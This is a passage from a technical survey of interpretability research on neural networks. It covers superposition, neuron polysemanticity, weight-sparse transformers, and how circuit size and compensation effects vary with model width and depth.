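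Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires if at least two of those features are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 50 such neurons and one of them is also connected to C. If A and C are present but B is absent, that neuron fires by mistake, but the average is only 0.02. Because few features are active at once, such mistakes stay small. The number of neurons can then grow more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

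The proof guarantees a saving in neurons only for very large sets of features. In its simplest version, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the obvious method needs.

A network that worked this way would be hard to read one neuron at a time, because each neuron would fire for many unrelated pairs. An analyst would have to find the right group of neurons and average their activations. Even a successful readout would not show that the network had learned anything, because Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights represents every pair.

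Trained networks that compute in superposition are harder to find. The best-known candidate had 50 neurons and seemed to calculate the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to unintended mixing between the inputs. The network embedded its inputs in directions that were not quite at right angles, and a residual connection carried them around the neurons to the output. This added a little of each input to the other outputs, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting for this.

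A network without superposition could calculate 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average error of 0.0833 per input. When the researchers removed the mixing, the trained networks no longer achieved a lower error than this on sparse inputs. The error of a network trained with mixing also rose to that level as soon as they continued training it without mixing. They could not fully explain how the original network worked, but its advantage clearly depended on the mixing.

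Other researchers then got a network to compute in superposition by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more. The 50 neurons now handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, so each neuron was shared by about a dozen inputs. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output was for the other input. With the usual squared error, the same network learned only half the functions, so width alone did not determine whether it computed in superposition.

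### How interference builds up over layers

Most of these examples have a single layer of neurons. In a network with several, each layer has to work with the errors of the layers before it. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) proposed a way to pack many small networks into one large network so that the small networks share its neurons. Some of their calculations for multiple layers were wrong, and the errors passed between layers would have grown too large. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which Linda Linsefors co-wrote, corrected the design.

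Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer contains many small networks with d neurons per layer, and only z of them are active on any input. While the number of features the large network can merely store grows exponentially with D, the number of small networks it can hold is at most roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the width therefore makes room for about four times as many small networks, in line with the number of weights. But the number of neurons only doubles, so each neuron is used by about twice as many small networks. A wide network filled to this limit would have more superposition in its neurons than a narrow one.

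The main source of error takes two layers to appear. In the first, the active networks leak signals into inactive ones through the neurons they share. In the second, the leaked signals come back to the active networks as noise. From then on, leaving out constant factors, the error at layer l is about

√((l − 1) × z × T) × d / D

If a large network with 1,000 neurons per layer contains 1,000 small networks with two neurons per layer each, and two of the small networks are active at a time, the error is 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.27 at layer 10. With 2,000 neurons per layer in the large network, the error is half as large at every layer and reaches 0.27 at layer 37. In this design, doubling the width allows about four times as many layers for the same error.

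The error would grow much faster without a way to suppress it. In the narrower example, it would multiply by about 1.4 at every layer and grow more than twentyfold over nine layers. The design prevents this with the flat part of the ReLU, which sets a neuron to zero if its only input is a small leak.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the theory with hand-coded weights. According to a comment on the post, the theory worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in a network small enough to run on a laptop. The 1,000-neuron example is at that limit, with two small-network neurons for each large one. At half the width, the limit would allow only 250 small networks, whose 500 neurons would fit into the 500-neuron layer without sharing. On this theory, a network has to be wide to compute reliably in superposition over several layers.

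Extra layers can also remove noise. Hänni and colleagues designed error-correction layers that let a deep network of width d imitate a circuit about d^1.5 wide. Someone reverse engineering such a network would find layers that correct errors but perform no step of the task.

The build-up of noise may also affect how a model arranges its circuits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit will use only a small share of the neurons, because every neuron that passes a signal also passes noise. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate study of pair detection, found dense circuits in a toy model. Linsefors also found dense circuits in one-layer toy models, but when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network, the models connected each circuit to only a few neurons. She called this evidence very preliminary. If it holds up, conclusions about superposition in one-layer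 models may not carry over to deep ones, whose circuits could be easier to isolate.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough dimensions to represent each one separately. Shi and colleagues give the example of features whose directions are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. If two such features in two dimensions are at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The features still do not interfere with each other, so an analyst could separate them perfectly by choosing different axes.

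Mixed neurons can also arise by chance, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. Suppose that at the start of training each of 1,000 features has a slightly stronger connection to one random neuron, and that training strengthens that connection. With 4,000 neurons, about 125 pairs of features would share a neuron. Doubling the neurons would halve that number, but reducing it to one pair would take about 500,000 neurons. Extra width would make the neurons cleaner, as it did in the modular-addition models, but large improvements would require many more neurons.

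### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged the idea that large models have mostly mixed neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied some of the best-known examples of mixed neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but after architectural improvements, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. The model size and training data were the same, so crowding had not caused the earlier difficulty.

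Cammarata also trained versions of the model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. Neurons became more specific as the models grew, but not noticeably less mixed. However, these are image models rather than transformers, and legibility is partly a matter of judgement.

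Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that in many neurons that appear to mix jobs, one job grew out of another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

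Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in its expert neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. The researchers still found some genuinely mixed neurons.

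*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, offers a different kind of evidence. It looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

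Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That should make deep models easier to analyse, because an analyst would not have to learn a new code for every layer. Facts were still spread out, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to it.

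The results also have practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not be enough to do this.

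### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

The residual stream can be in superposition even if nearly every neuron represents only one concept. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons that all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. If even a tenth of those neurons represent different concepts, the stream carries far more features than it has dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws the same distinction for models near full capacity. She expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

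*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3 but only 1.4-fold in Granite.

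The Gemma figures also allow a rough comparison of width and depth. The smallest model has 18 layers and a stream of 640 dimensions, and the largest has 62 layers and 5,376 dimensions. In an average layer, the number of neurons needed per stream dimension fell from 1.2 to 0.9, because the stream's width grew faster than the number of neurons needed. The total over all layers rose from 22 to 53 per dimension, because the larger model has more than three times as many layers. An active neuron is not the same thing as a feature, and later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote, so these ratios measure crowding only indirectly.

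## Does widening help if the number of connections is held fixed?

Widening an ordinary transformer gives its features more dimensions, but it also gives an analyst many more connections to explain. Doubling the width of both the residual stream and the MLPs quadruples the number of weights between them. Gao and colleagues could widen their weight-sparse transformers without adding nonzero weights, which makes their study the most direct test of width so far.

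### Training with few connections

Each model starts with all its weights in use. After every training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the number they keep over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. They also allow only a quarter of the activations at each point in the model to be nonzero.

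Weights are set to exactly zero to keep superposition from tangling the circuits, since a zero weight can't carry interference. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this guarantee the method's big advantage.

To measure how tangled a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which it must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one task, the model decides whether a list should end with one bracket or two. In another, it decides whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they pruned the model to a loss of 0.15, which means it gives the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They took the geometric mean of the circuits' connection counts so that one huge circuit would not dominate the result. For example, circuits with 10, 100 and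 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 370.

### Wider models with the same number of connections

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of similar loss does not isolate the effect of width, because the models generally differ in both sparsity and size. Removing weights makes a model of a given size predict worse, so a sparse model generally has to be larger than a dense model to reach a similar loss.

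Gao and colleagues therefore also varied the hidden dimension while keeping the number of layers constant. At any one width, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening improved this trade-off, so a wider model could have smaller circuits at the same loss. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models predicted better and had smaller circuits.

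A small calculation suggests why. Suppose 40,960 nonzero weights connect a stream of 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 neurons. Each neuron reads from 10 dimensions on average, and each dimension feeds 40 neurons. In a model twice as wide, the same 40,960 weights connect 2,048 dimensions to 8,192 neurons, so each neuron reads from 5 dimensions and each dimension feeds 20 neurons. An analyst who starts from one neuron has half as many connections to follow. The wider model can also do everything the narrower one can, by leaving the extra neurons unused.

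The wider model has another advantage, since it can place each connection in four times as many positions. It can therefore store more information in the arrangement of its connections, even with the same number of them. Training it also takes more compute, because the researchers still calculate updates for the weights that are zero. They describe the change only as a larger hidden dimension, so the test cannot show whether the improvement came from the wider stream or from the additional neurons and heads that usually come with it.

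A second measure also favoured width, though less clearly. The researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and checked how well the circuit still worked. If it still works well, an analyst only has to explain when each node is on, not how strongly. Circuits from wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally tolerated this restriction better, but the results were very noisy. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but generally less tolerant of the restriction.

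### Is it the width or the sparsity?

Other studies suggest that width helps mainly because it lets a model be sparse without losing much performance. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories. All had dense weights and a 256-dimensional residual stream, but they varied in MLP width and in the limit on how many MLP neurons could be active at once.

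They then tested how easy the neurons were to describe. A language model read passages that strongly activated a neuron, wrote a description and used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in other passages. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
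| Dense | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the dense MLPs 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and limiting the active neurons at that width raised it by another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the sparse model's advantage to sparsity rather than width, but their comparison includes no narrow sparse model. According to a formula they fitted to all 35 models, making the MLPs about 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase in loss from cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8.

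They also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse model's neurons, so the same computation can be far harder to read when a model performs it with fewer neurons.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, kept the architecture the same and changed only the sparsity. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model for a short rule describing when that weight mattered, accepting the rule only if it also worked on new text. In a model with about 98 percent of its weights at zero, 9.6 percent of the remaining weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 percent in its dense counterpart. The share was 15 percent in one of Gao and colleagues' models, which still left most of the remaining weights without a reliable rule.

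### Two steps across eleven layers

A simple task may need only a small part of a deep model. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its two steps, in the first and eleventh layers, are connected through two dimensions of the residual stream. One MLP neuron writes a signal for any opening quotation mark to the first dimension. Another writes a positive value for a double mark, or a negative one for a single mark, to the second. The attention head uses the first dimension as its key and the second as its value.

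The head's query hardly depends on the text. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by only 0.000026 nats.

An analyst still has to confirm that the nine layers between these steps add nothing to the explanation. In a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer, any of the 73,728 neurons in those layers could write to each of the two dimensions. In a weight-sparse model, nearly all of them can be ruled out because their weights to those dimensions are zero. Extra layers can therefore add much more searching in a dense model than in a weight-sparse one, even when they add no steps to the circuit.

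This shortcut is also more trustworthy than one in a trained replacement for the model, because the string circuit consists of the model's own weights. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders, a popular type of replacement, can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

The circuit that tracks a variable's type also has two main steps, but the researchers understood it less well. Suppose the code contains "current = set()" and later uses "current" again. A head in the fifth layer copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". At the later "current", a head in the seventh layer finds the matching name at "set()" and copies the type. The two heads work together much like a previous-token head and an induction head.

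The seven attention channels in this circuit have 100 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the main parts of the string circuit. Gao and colleagues believe that the model uses this algorithm but consider the circuit only partly interpretable. The two steps are closer together than in the string circuit, so the distance between layers doesn't explain the difference. The two circuits perform different tasks. They also come from different models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million parameters in total and the variable circuit from one with 475 million.

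### Is there a matching test of depth?

Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of layers while keeping the width and number of connections fixed. Their closest comparison used a four-layer sparse model trained to match a dense model layer by layer. Its circuit for closing strings resembled the one in a deeper sparse model. When they changed the four-layer model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. This suggests that the mechanism stays recognisable at different depths, but the two sparse models also differed in their training.

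The circuit for nested brackets shows how an additional layer can complicate a sparse model. A head in the third layer averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a head in the fifth layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The fourth layer also writes to the dimension that stores the average, mostly amplifying what the third layer wrote. Removing the fourth layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a rescaled version of the third layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007.

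The researchers therefore left out the fourth layer and strengthened the third layer's signal to compensate. They also left out 48 neurons in the last MLP. Together, the omitted parts have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network, in addition to the simplified circuit's 283. The researchers could give the short explanation only because they had worked out that the omitted parts were redundant. Kruthoff's three-layer addition models had similar redundancy, so sparse weights do not prevent layers from sharing a function.

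Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse eight-layer models to predict steps in simple mathematical proofs, then checked some of their results on four-layer models. In these checks, circuits from different models shared about as many groups of connections as expected by chance. But Sheng and Fu measured how much circuits overlapped and did not test whether deeper models had larger ones. There is therefore evidence that width can reduce circuit size, but no comparable evidence about depth.

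### Do small circuits show what the model does?

The width result also depends on whether pruning finds the circuits the model uses. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's nodes severely damages performance on the task, but the circuit may work differently when the rest of the model is running.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, tested this on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit was more than 95 percent accurate with about 30 nodes, while the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10.

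Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him". If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent even when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. But many of the circuits that pruning found gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in those sentences.

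The replication replaced each removed node's value with zero instead of its average, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. With averages, the circuit for "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained that in a large network, a search can get almost any result with very few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects cancel. A wider model gives the search more nodes to choose from, so some of the apparent benefit of width could come from the pruning method.

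The bracket circuit passed a more demanding test, because it predicted mistakes in the full model. The circuit relies on an average, so it should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is below the 0.1 average for a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. The full model mistook long nested lists for flat ones, and so did dense models of similar ability.

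### Finding sparse parts in ordinary models

Weight-sparse models are expensive to train and run partly because manufacturers design graphics processors to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations per second but only about 60 trillion of other kinds, and scattered nonzero weights cannot make good use of the faster hardware. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that Barez and colleagues still described as unsolved in November 2026. Some nodes still served several purposes, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that hidden dimensions in the millions, rather than thousands, might fix this, but that would make training even more expensive.

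Starting with a trained dense model takes less compute, but just deleting its smaller or less useful weights may not help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this to transformers that classify images, and their circuits became slightly larger on average. Draye and colleagues instead continued training language models with a penalty on attention links. The models kept their original loss, and their circuits used fewer heads and connections. This may have worked better because further training lets a model reorganise its computation around the remaining connections.

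*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. This creates intermediate units that each read from and write to only a few dimensions. For the same approximation accuracy, the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections than those from transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLPs. Splitting the matrices exactly into dense factors did not give the same advantage, so the benefit came from the sparse connections and not merely from the new units.

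Parameter decomposition also splits a model's weights into simpler parts, but it checks more strictly that the parts are real. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each matrix as a sum of components that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap. The researchers trained the components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The model must still work when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded components to remove, which makes it harder for a small circuit to succeed through cancellations.

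Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, most components spanned several heads. Attending to the previous token, for example, involved several heads, although earlier studies had usually attributed it to single heads. Counting heads can therefore overstate how many separate mechanisms a wide attention layer contains. They studied only this model, so they could not measure how the number of components changes with depth or width.

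## Do the small-model findings hold in full-size language models?

Most of the mechanisms described so far come from models with a few layers. In 2022, a researcher who had released 12 language models with one to four layers argued for starting with such models, where analysts make faster progress because complicated mechanisms have few layers in which to build up. Although the ultimate goal is to understand large models, the researcher argued that small ones could reveal mechanisms that recur in large ones, as induction heads had, and could teach people how to reverse engineer transformers in general. The researcher expected enough of this to carry over to large models, but called that a personal guess that needed careful testing.

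Others have since tested it, though mostly on models that grow deeper and wider together.

### The same algorithm in larger circuits

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters perform four simple tasks, including the one about Mary and John. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80 percent of its performance.

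All the models from 160 million parameters up used much the same mechanism as GPT-2 small to complete the sentence about Mary and John. The share of the effect that passed through the expected heads was generally above 50 percent at each step of the mechanism, and above 70 percent at the last step. There were small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of repetition-detecting head.

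Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models had more heads and MLPs. The correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But they measured model size by total number of parameters, so these correlations do not show whether depth or width made the circuits larger.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* allows a closer comparison because some of its five Pythia models have the same width or the same number of layers. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the text. The table shows one circuit per model, with its number of connections calculated from the share that the search kept. The last column shows how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, where 0 means no difference.

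| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Stream dimensions | Possible connections | Connections kept | Difference from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 512 | 1,324 | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 768 | 11,467 | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2,100 | 0.50 |

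Circuit size does not always increase with the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has about six times as many parameters as Pythia-160m but a smaller circuit. It also has fewer heads in total, 128 compared with 144.

Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b have equally wide residual streams, and their circuits match the full models about equally well. Pythia-1.4b has 50 percent more layers and twice as many heads per layer, and its circuit has more than twice as many connections. Because the models differ in both layers and heads, we can't tell from this pair how much each contributed to the larger circuit.

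Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of layers and heads, but Pythia-1.4b has a residual stream twice as wide. Its circuit has 40 percent fewer connections. But the researchers pruned it with a threshold one step looser, and a single step changes circuit size by a factor of two or three, so the threshold alone could explain the difference without any benefit from width.

Comparing circuits connection by connection can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the search in the same model, with common or rare words, they found circuits with different connections that did the same job. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by the circuits for most groups of words recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Since circuits found in one model can differ in their connections, finding different connections in a deeper model is weak evidence that it uses a different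 mechanism.

### Are circuits harder to find in larger models?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit discovery on four models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They kept between 0.1 and 100 percent of each model's connections and measured how closely the resulting circuits matched the full model's performance. An average error of 0 is perfect, and randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7. The table shows the results for the best method overall, a more accurate version of edge attribution patching.

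| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Error, Mary and John | Error, simple multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 0.03 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The error did not rise with model size on the task about Mary and John. The choice of task affected the error more than model size did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error ranged from almost zero on arithmetic to 0.22 on difficult science questions.

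However, the score depends on the share of connections kept, and 1 percent of the connections between heads is about 5,000 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 95 in GPT-2 small. Model size also limits the choice of method. Mueller and colleagues could test connections one by one only in the two smallest models, because this took too long to be practical in the others.

The benchmark also tested whether models store the carry when they add, as Kruthoff's small models seemed to. Adding the units produces a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If part of the model's activations stores the carry, replacing that part with its value from the second sum should change the first answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, such replacements gave the predicted answer 65 percent of the time. Similar replacements for the answer to a multiple-choice question worked up to 100 percent of the time. Llama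 may add in a different way, or it may store the carry at positions the researchers did not search.

A larger model does not have to use a larger circuit for a simple task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many possible connections as GPT-2, but its condensed circuits were of similar size. Across three sizes of Qwen3, larger models had smaller circuits for verb agreement and repeated sequences, but not for two other tasks. These results show how small a circuit can become with extra training, and the original model's circuit may be much larger. GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task needed 58 connections after the extra training and 256 before, at the same accuracy.

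In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measured localisation by counting how many attention heads had to be removed before a model lost 80 percent of its performance.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Mary and John | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
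| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two Qwen models have the same number of layers, and widening the model did not increase the count on any task. Venkatesh attributes Qwen's low counts to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Removing one shared set therefore disrupts several heads at once. Pythia and Qwen also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design.

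A low count may also do little to locate the mechanism. In both of these Qwen models, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer of other models ruined their predictions in general. So a head there may be necessary for almost everything the model does without carrying out the particular steps an analyst wants to find.

Findings from smaller models can still reduce the work on larger ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used the importance of parts in one model to predict which parts matter in a larger one. For three pairs of Llama 3 models doing subtraction, the predicted circuits performed about as well as those found directly. An analyst can use such predictions to decide where to look, but still has to work out what the parts do.

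### Tracing a circuit in an 80-layer model

Some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in small ones first. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined one in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind with 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They studied how the model, after identifying the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds its letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers suspected that the smaller model did poorly because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task needed a model as large as Chinchilla.

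They first measured each part's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later parts. Since the residual stream is a sum, one run of the model gives the direct effects of all 5,200 heads and MLPs. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect. Patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy.

Lieberum and colleagues then worked backwards from these last parts of the circuit. A head in layer 24 moves information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Later heads, including one in layer 40, use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. MLPs in the early and middle layers seem to prepare the information at each letter. The traced part of the circuit has only a few steps, although the researchers did not confirm every connection.

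The heads were easier to find than to explain. Three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough to choose between A, B, C and D, and these dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list. But when the labels were random capital letters instead, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were numbers, the model did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Choosing an item by its place in the list is therefore only a partial description of what the heads do.

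The direct effects also did not match the effects of patching parts one at a time. Patching the two parts with the largest direct effects changed the answer much less than expected. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but elsewhere in their results they suspected that other parts were compensating.

### When later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played. They replaced one layer's attention output with the same layer's output from other prompts and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

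In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score on average. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the model in these experiments was trained without dropout, so backup can develop without it.

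Removing an important part of a model can have little effect if later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose a middle layer adds 2 to the right answer's score. If an analyst removes it and later layers restore 70 percent of what was lost, the score falls by only 0.6. Removing a layer near the output that adds 1, with nothing after it to compensate, lowers the score by the full 1. Ablation would rank the second layer above the first, though it contributes half as much.

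Some of the compensation comes from late MLPs rather than backups. These MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely word, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promotes the word is missing. If an attention layer adds 2 to the score and an MLP responds by subtracting 1.4, the attention layer's net contribution is 0.6. Ablation gives the right total but doesn't show how the two layers produced it. McGrath and colleagues found that changes in attention mattered more after ablations in earlier layers, while changes in the MLPs accounted for almost all of the response by layer 23.

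This is a problem of depth, because a part can respond to a missing output only if it comes later in the model. Heads in the same layer can duplicate one another's work, as they did in some of the addition models, but they can't increase their output in response to the removal of another head in that layer. In Chinchilla, direct effects and ablation results agreed much better in the late layers, where few later parts remained to compensate.

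An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring direct effects or by removing a part together with its backup. But measuring direct effects misses parts that work through later layers, such as the head in layer 24 of the larger Chinchilla. Removing parts together takes many more tests, since that model has about 13 million pairs of heads. McGrath and colleagues studied only one model, so they did not show that backup increases with depth.

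### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Layers can also counteract one another in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, most strongly in the first two-thirds of the layers. The average cosine similarity between their vectors was about −0.2, so if both vectors have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

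Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Csordás and colleagues had found that layers in the first half of Llama models mostly cancel what is already in the residual stream, and much of this may be each layer cancelling the one before. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its cancellation to match. Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 percent.

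Corrections were more frequent for tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered about 12 corrections on average, while the word "sustainability" triggered about 8. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit. A feature that an analyst finds in one layer's output may therefore be a candidate that the next layer removes.

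GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so analysts who based their expectations on GPT-2 small would not have encountered this complication, even though that model has 12 layers.

### Counting a repeated feature once

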